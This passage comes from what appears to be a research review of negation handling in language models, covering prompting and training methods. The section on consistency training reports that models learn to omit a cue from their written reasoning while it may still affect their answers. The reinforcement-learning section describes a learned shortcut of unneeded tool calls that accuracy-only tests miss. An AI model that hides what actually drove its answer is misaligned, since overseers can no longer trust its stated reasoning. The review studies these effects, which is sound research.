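| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.4% | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.3% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | 74.2% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion weights) | 64.7% | 69.4% | 70.5% |

Explaining the correct label raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average. Explaining every label added almost nothing for negation but helped more elsewhere. On HANS, for instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.1% with labels only, 78.3% with the correct label explained, and 85.4% with every label explained.

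The gain on negation may come from the model writing out its reasoning, whether or not the examples contain explanations. On ANLI, GPT-4o did about the same with examples that explained the correct label as with label-only examples and a request to think step by step. Honda and Oka didn't run that comparison on the negation test.

Explanations sometimes lowered accuracy on new SNLI questions, which came from the same source as the examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.8% with labels alone to 82.7% with an explanation for every label. The researchers suggest that following the patterns in the examples already works well on such questions. So accuracy may have fallen partly because the model relied less on shortcuts, such as the link between negation and contradiction, but the results aren't detailed enough to check.

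### Asking for reasoning

Most early evidence that reasoning helps with negation comes from prompts that changed several things at once. In the NeQA study by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt that reversed the inverse scaling added both examples and reasoning, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. ScoNe's reasoning prompt likewise combined reasoning with examples chosen to match each query.

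Asking older models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) tested dozens of models on syllogisms with words such as "implausible" and found that their reasoning was not robust to this kind of negation.

A better comparison uses the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Gu and Chen did this with GPT-5.4 and found that more reasoning made it better at nested negations but worse at questions with "all" and "some". *SyntaxBench* (2026) also found mixed effects, though its tasks were about the characters in a text and didn't involve negation. With one prompt example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with its reasoning mode on and 89.9% with it off, while the mode made little difference to Gemma 4 31B.

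The strongest models can handle negation almost perfectly when the prompt defines it precisely. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of logical rules and told them how to interpret "not". In some systems, "not X" means only that nobody can prove X, and a statement can be undefined rather than true or false. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test. The reasoning model o4-mini came close, but scored 81% when the correct verdict was "undefined".

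The best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the definition. All the open models were sensitive to rule order in more than half of the shuffled versions, although the order made no logical difference. The results show that errors with "not" aren't inevitable in current models, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Prompts that warn about negation

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to watch for negation. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tested four short additions to the question "Is the following statement True or False?":

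- A warning to "Pay attention to any negation and distractors", with distractors described as sentences that don't make sense.
- A warning that lists words such as "not", "no" and "never".
- A statement that the model is a linguistic expert who understands negation words.
- A statement that the model is an expert in analysing negation.

The test had about 90,000 sentences, built from templates. The table shows overall accuracy for three of the five models.

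| Model | No addition | Negation and distractors | List of words | Linguistic expert | Negation expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.7% |

Granite's gain of 3.2 points was the largest. The other two models, GPT-2 Large and FLAN-T5 Base, stayed close to 50% with every prompt.

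The study also reports a gain of 25 points for Granite on sentences containing distractors, from 7.2% to 32.4%. Label bias probably explains at least part of this gain. On these sentences, GPT-2 Large scored 86% without any addition and Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 4%, although both were near chance overall. Models that each preferred one answer would get such extreme scores if most of the sentences had the same correct answer. A warning could then raise the score just by making the model more likely to give that answer.

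The list of negation words increased attention to the last negation word in four of the five models. Only one of those four, Granite, became more accurate overall. Drawing attention to "not" therefore does not guarantee that the model will use it correctly, which fits the finding that models often register the word even when they answer wrongly.

### When worked examples do harm

Examples with written reasoning can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the science questions in GPQA. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, along with detailed solutions of the kind DeepSeek-R1 produces.

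Every model did worse with these examples than without any. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and 1% to 5% on GPQA. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4% to 8% on GPQA.

In one study, models copied steps from problems that looked similar but had a different structure. In one case, people in the example problem could not sit next to each other. In the query, they could have a neighbour on one side but not on both, but the model applied the stricter rule from the example.

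Another of their cases is less convincing. The query asks for numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The model took from the example the idea that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The researchers call this a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but even the four smallest digits add up to 10.

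Wang and colleagues then let the models reason with an example in the prompt but removed the example before the final answer. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. A longer procedure did better than using no examples. In it, the model compares the example problem with the query, notes which methods carry over, and solves the query without seeing the example's solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 34% to 48%, a gain of about four problems on a test of 30.

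The study didn't test negation, but choosing examples by similarity is risky for negated questions. The most similar example may be the same question without the negation, and the model might copy its answer.

### When to use no examples

Leaving out the examples removes any cues they would have introduced, but not those the model learned in training. This makes most sense for a reasoning model that already knows the task and can follow an instruction about the answer's format. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without examples because it found that few-shot prompts could lower performance. A base model may need examples to recognise the task.

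Higher average accuracy isn't enough reason to keep a set of examples. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the emotion in sentences about men and women. Without examples, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 52% of the relevant sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With one set of examples, the figures were 88% and 42%. The average of the two groups rose from 60% to 65%, but the gap between them grew from 16 to 46 points. This was an extreme case; across random draws of examples, the model's largest gap for any emotion averaged 18 points.

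A sensible approach is to start without examples and add a balanced set only if it improves accuracy on queries where relying on the suspected cue would give the wrong label.

### Rewriting in affirmative terms

Removing the negation avoids the problem if the new wording means the same thing. That depends on whether the negated expression leaves only one alternative.

| Original | Affirmative version | Same meaning? |
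|---|---|---|
| The switch is not on. | The switch is off. | Yes, if it has only two positions |
| The soup is not hot. | The soup is cold. | No, it may be lukewarm |
| Do not use more than 100 words. | Use 100 words or fewer. | Yes |
| Do not mention sheep. | Write about cows and pigs. | No, the original also allows hens |

The affirmative version of the last instruction has the advantage of not naming sheep, but it narrows the topic and doesn't explicitly rule out a passing reference to them. When a prohibition is essential, the writer can state both what to do and what to avoid.

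Asking the affirmative version of a yes-or-no question and then swapping the answers is an exact solution to the problem of negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that 29 models averaged about 69% accuracy on "Is it correct that...?" and "Is it valid to conclude that...?", compared with 33.6% on the versions with "not". Swapping the answers to the affirmative questions would therefore have roughly doubled the score on the questions with "not".

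Label bias may account for part of this difference, because most of the inferences are valid, so Yes is the correct answer to most of the affirmative questions. It can't account for all of it, because 26 of the 29 models still did better on affirmative questions than on negated ones when valid and invalid inferences counted equally.

Ordinary sentences are harder to convert automatically. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) collected 153,273 pairs of negated sentences and affirmative versions by translating text from other languages back into English. The pairs improved results on tasks including natural language inference and sentiment analysis. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) kept the original sentence and added an affirmative paraphrase, which improved results on CondaQA and five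 other tasks. Keeping the original is useful because it preserves any meaning lost in the paraphrase.

A model that misunderstands negation may also rewrite it badly. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gives examples from older models. When asked to remove the negation from a sentence, ChatGPT changed "can't" to "cannot". Llama-2-7B refused some requests on the grounds that the sentence was factually incorrect or incoherent. This objection was reasonable for sentences like "Large amounts of heat are wasted when the boiler is not insulated", which becomes false without "not".

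Even replacing one negation word with another can change the meaning. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to check their negated questions, and it rejected 21,426 for not preserving the meaning of the original under negation. About 84% of the rejected questions used "never", and most of these were rejected because the word adds a reference to time. Human annotators often disagreed about such questions, so a writer who rewords a negation should check that the correct answer has not changed.

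## Training models to rely less on shortcuts

A better prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model's weaknesses with "not" return when the prompt changes. Training can correct them more permanently, but it can also teach new shortcuts, because a model may learn any rule that lowers its training error.

### Adaptive logit inversion training

Yoon and colleagues found that "not" often shifts a model's scores in the right direction but too weakly to change the answer. Their training method, adaptive logit inversion training (ALiT), teaches the model to make the same shift more strongly. For each pair of plain and negated questions, it builds a target from the logits of the original, untrained model:

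target logits = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits)

With β = 1, the target equals the logits the model already gives for the negated question. Larger values extend the effect of "not". The method sets β for each pair as follows:

1. It measures the model's confidence as m, the gap between the two highest logits for the plain question.
2. It finds the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other token beats the original answer by at least m.
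3. It reduces β to 20 if the result is higher, and uses β = 1 if extending the shift can never produce the required margin.

In an invented example, "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 10 and 6 for the plain question, and 8 and 7 for the negated one. Adding "not" raises the log-odds of "Paris" over "Madrid" by 3, from −4 to −1, but the model still answers "Madrid". The target is +4, so β must satisfy −4 + 3β = 4, which gives about 2.7.

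If "Madrid" had led by 1 on the plain question, the same shift of 3 would put "Paris" ahead by 2, and β would stay at 1. If "not" had moved the original log-odds by 0.2, β would need to be 40, but it is capped at 20, which would leave the two cities tied.

Training then adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer resemble the target. A second term in the training objective penalises the model for changing its answers to plain questions.

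Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 question pairs from PopQA, one of the two sets of facts in their benchmark. On new PopQA questions, the model changed its answer on 96.6% of negated questions, up from 58.1% before training. On the other five datasets, the share rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

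They compared ALiT with three other methods, using the same question pairs and the same protection for plain questions:

- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer.
- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a chosen alternative.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the alternative relative to that of the original answer.

In the table, "right kind" is the share of changed answers that belong to the right category, such as cities. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer in each category, averaged over categories.

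| Method | Changed, PopQA | Right kind | Diversity | Changed, other five | Right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

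Unlikelihood training and DPO almost always changed the answer on PopQA, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Unlikelihood training penalises "Madrid" without providing a replacement. DPO provides an alternative, but its objective depends only on the difference between the two answers, so a model can satisfy it by making "Madrid" very improbable without making any other city likely.

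### How fine-tuning created a stock answer

The first two columns multiplied together give the rate at which a method produced a changed answer of the right kind. Supervised fine-tuning had a slightly higher rate than ALiT on PopQA and on the other datasets, but this is misleading because its answers had low diversity. On PopQA, a single answer made up about 92% of the fine-tuned model's answers in an average category.

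Such a model has learned a new shortcut, relying even more than the original model on a default answer, such as "Paris" for any negated question about capitals. Fine-tuning raised the rate of changed answers from 53.2% to 94.8% when the correct answer to the plain question differed from the default, but lowered it from 34.2% to 18.8% when the two were the same. This decline doesn't show in the overall average because most questions don't have the default as their answer.

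The researchers probably encouraged the shortcut by drawing each question's alternative answer at random from the answers to other questions of the same type. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. A model that ignores the country and gives each answer a probability of 1% has an average training loss of log 100, or 4.605. A model that excludes the original answer and divides the probability equally among the other 99 has a loss of log 99, or 4.595. Learning what to exclude therefore lowers the loss by only 0.01. If the model then always gives its most probable answer, a tiny preference for one city can make it answer every question with that city. Supervised fine-tuning with better targets might avoid this problem.

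ALiT raised the rate to 67.1% when the original answer wasn't the default and to 40.2% when it was. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%, since an average of two groups can't exceed the higher one. A different weighting of the datasets might explain the discrepancy. If the group figures are right, the trained model still repeated its default answer in about 60% of the cases where it should have avoided it.

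Every negated question in the benchmark requires a new answer, so a model could also succeed by avoiding its first choice whenever it sees "not". That rule would fail on "Which city that is not on the coast is the capital of Spain?", where the answer is still Madrid. DeBERTa failed on double negation after training on single negations, which shows that such gaps in training data can matter. Adding questions with irrelevant and double negations would show whether ALiT teaches a model what the negation applies to or only to avoid its first choice. The results also come from training a single model.

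### Further pretraining on negation

Other researchers have tried to improve how models handle negation before training them for any particular task. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* continued pretraining BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks made from Wikipedia text. In the first, the model is given one sentence and predicts whether the next will contain a negation. In the second, it is given two sentences and predicts whether the second is the true continuation of the first. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images".

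The researchers made the false continuations by adding a negation to half of the sentences and removing one from the other half. If they had only added negations, "not" would have become a sign of a false continuation, and the training would have taught the kind of shortcut it was meant to prevent.

The paper reports gains of 1.8% to 9.1% on CondaQA, the set of questions about edited passages. The second task raised BERT-large's accuracy from 48.5% to 51.9% and its consistency across the versions of each passage from 3.6% to 11.1%. Combining both tasks produced smaller gains, to 50.3% accuracy and 4.9% consistency.

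Tan and Blanco extended the first task to 1.8 million examples covering affixes, single words and phrases. Training on affixes such as "un-" gave the best results on CondaQA. RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 68.0% with affixes and to 65.2% with single words. Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 58.9% to 59.6% with affixes, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Most of RoBERTa's gain may have little to do with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco gave the models the same amount of extra pretraining on ordinary next-sentence prediction, using text without negations. They conclude that this generic training doesn't help. It did make both Llama models worse, but it raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 9.8 points to 63.9%, compared with a gain of 13.9 points with affixes.

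The advantage of affixes also shrank in a fairer comparison. The original affix data contained far more distinct expressions than the data for the other two types. When each type had six expressions with equal numbers of examples, affixes still led the next type, but by only 0.3 points in RoBERTa and 0.1 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Affix training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on ScoNe, the test of negation scope, from 53.4% to 64.4%. This is still below the 66% scored by a rule that ignores negation altogether. Without results for each arrangement of negations, the higher score isn't evidence that the model interprets scope better.

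### Consistency training against prompt cues

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. It suits cues that should never affect the answer, such as a black square beside one option. In the version that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first answers a question without the cue. The researchers then add the cue and fine-tune the model to give its earlier response, so they don't need to know the correct answer.

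The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on one cue, a user's suggestion that a certain option is right, and tested it on others. They measured a cue's effect as how often the model chose the wrong option the cue favoured, minus how often it chose that option without the cue. They fine-tuned a control model in the same way on its own answers, but without cues.

| Misleading examples | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
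|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares beside the correct options | 52 points | 34 points | 21 points |
| Bets whose outcomes match their expected value | 34 points | 33 points | 25 points |

Training on a user's suggestion thus gave some protection against misleading prompt examples. But more than half of the improvement with squares also appeared in the control, so only about 13 of the 31 points came from consistency training.

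### Does the model only hide the cue?

A model trained to reproduce its earlier response also learns to leave the cue out of its written reasoning, because the earlier response never mentioned it. If the cue still affects the answer, its influence becomes harder to detect. Imran and colleagues observed this effect and proposed an alternative called rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and a reward makes some of them more likely in future.

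The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let p be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and p₀ the share that match when it is absent. The reward for an answer given with the cue is:

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

T is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, a matching answer receives a reward of −0.21 and any other answer receives +0.14. These rewards push p towards p₀. The reward depends only on the final answers, so the model can mention the cue in its reasoning without a direct penalty.

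Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B using prompts in which the cue was an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on that cue and five new ones. When the models switched to the cued option, they mentioned the cue much less often after training on whole responses. Rate matching did not significantly reduce these mentions for any of the five new cues, and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue more often than before when it was black squares.

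Mentions of a cue can become less frequent because training has removed most of its influence. A larger share of the remaining switches is then due to chance, and the model has no reason to mention the cue in those cases. This can't easily explain the results for GPT-OSS-20B, because training on whole responses reduced its mentions without reducing its average rate of switching on the new cues. The concern about hidden influence is therefore well supported for this model. Rate matching doesn't guarantee that a model will mention a cue that influences it either, since it also made GPT-OSS-20B mention the training cue less.

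### Correct cues lose their effect too

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four forms of consistency training on the same data. They match whole responses, rates, the model's internal values or its attention patterns. The models answered with a single letter, and the cue in training was again a suggested answer.

The table shows how often a cue made a model choose the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without the cue. In the "wrong example" columns, the prompt includes a solved example that repeats the question with the wrong label.

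| Training | Gemma 2 2B: suggestion | Squares | Wrong example | Llama 3.1 8B: suggestion | Squares | Wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 28% | 43% |
| Match responses | 12% | 29% | 51% | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Match internal values | 24% | 44% | 54% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Match attention | 26% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 24% | 39% |
| Match rates | 9% | 20% | 33% | 4% | 21% | 25% |

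All four methods worked against the cue used in training, but they protected less consistently against misleading examples. Only rate matching clearly reduced the effect of the wrong example in both models, and no method clearly reduced the effect of squares in both. Some of rate matching's success with Gemma may reflect a preference for the letter D. The trained model answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours one letter will seem to resist cues for the others.

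The researchers also tested cues that pointed to the correct option. All four methods reduced the influence of these cues about as much as that of misleading ones, so the models had learned to give cues less weight rather than judge whether they were right. This is because a model can satisfy the training objective perfectly by ignoring the cues.

Protection also depended on the cue's position. Every cue in training came before the question, and when a cue came at the end of the prompt instead, matching internal values or attention removed less than a tenth of its effect. The trained models still used the attention heads that carry cues to the answer, which *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) had examined earlier. Resetting those heads to the values they have without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors.

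These results suggest that consistency training shouldn't treat "not" as a cue. A model trained to give the same answer with and without "not" would learn to answer "Madrid" to both questions about Spain. The method would make sense only for negations that don't affect the answer, such as "and green is not red" at the end of a hypothesis. The training would also need examples in which "not" does change the answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore the word. None of these studies tried this.

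### Training a model to learn from flawed examples

Another approach is to train a model to ignore spurious correlations in the examples it reads, whatever the cue. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained small transformers from scratch to do this. The main task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs, which the transformers received as lists of numbers. In the examples, most waterbirds appeared against a water background and most landbirds against land.

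Ordinary training failed in two ways. The transformer memorised the task and ignored its examples, so its accuracy on the hardest group of images was about the same with 2 examples as with 512. It also did worse on birds against an unusual background. The researchers made two changes:

- They shuffled the order of the numbers differently for each training sequence. A fixed rule no longer worked, so the model had to use the examples.
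- They kept the correlation in the examples but removed it from the queries, which showed each kind of bird equally often over land and water. Relying on the background then increased the training error.

The resulting model matched or outperformed models trained with standard methods on this task. The researchers report that the approach also worked on a version of MultiNLI, where the model had to recognise contradictions and the spurious feature was whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

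The skill carried over to new tasks only when they had no spurious correlation. The bird model told pairs of bird species apart with 99.7% accuracy, although these photographs came from the same collection as its training images. It also scored 98.5% on pairs of amphibian and mammal categories from a different collection. But when the researchers made the background signal much stronger, the model scored 100% on birds with the usual background and 0% on the others, the same as a rule based on background alone. It had apparently learned to ignore one feature rather than to recognise spurious features in general.

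Training on many artificial tasks helped. To create them, the researchers took pairs of animal and plant categories and gave a minority of each category some features of the other, varying the categories and features between sequences. The resulting model handled new categories well and did about as well on the original bird task as the model trained for it, but it still failed completely with the strongest background signal. The method requires labels for the spurious feature during training, and these small transformers aren't language models, so the results don't show that it would work for ordinary few-shot prompts.

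### Shortcuts from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can create shortcuts based on prompt cues as well as reduce them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems using web search and a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. All the factual questions contained an irrelevant cue, such as a request to put the answer between certain tags.

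After training, a label resembling a web index entry made the model search the web on mathematics problems. On one set of school problems, its search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. A needless search carries no penalty if the answer is still right, so a test that measured only accuracy could miss the shortcut.

The researchers then varied how often the request for tags appeared with factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of math problems.

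| Cue examples that were factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut appeared when the cue went with one label at least 80% of the time, and almost disappeared at 70% and below. The link between "Nobody" and contradiction in SNLI is above this threshold. The threshold comes from one cue and a single training run at each level, so other datasets can't be assumed safe below it.

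Correlation alone wasn't enough to create a shortcut. Attaching cues that suggested programming to all the mathematics problems caused little extra use of Python on factual questions. The model improved greatly on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it forms shortcuts only to tools it has learned to use well. The wording of the cue also mattered, since attaching programming cues to factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

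Penalising each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary reduced the extra searches to 0.3 points or less, with little or no loss of accuracy. The penalty also removed nearly all searches on problems without the cue. That is the right behaviour for mathematics, but a model that had stopped searching entirely would get the same result, so the test also needs questions that require a search.
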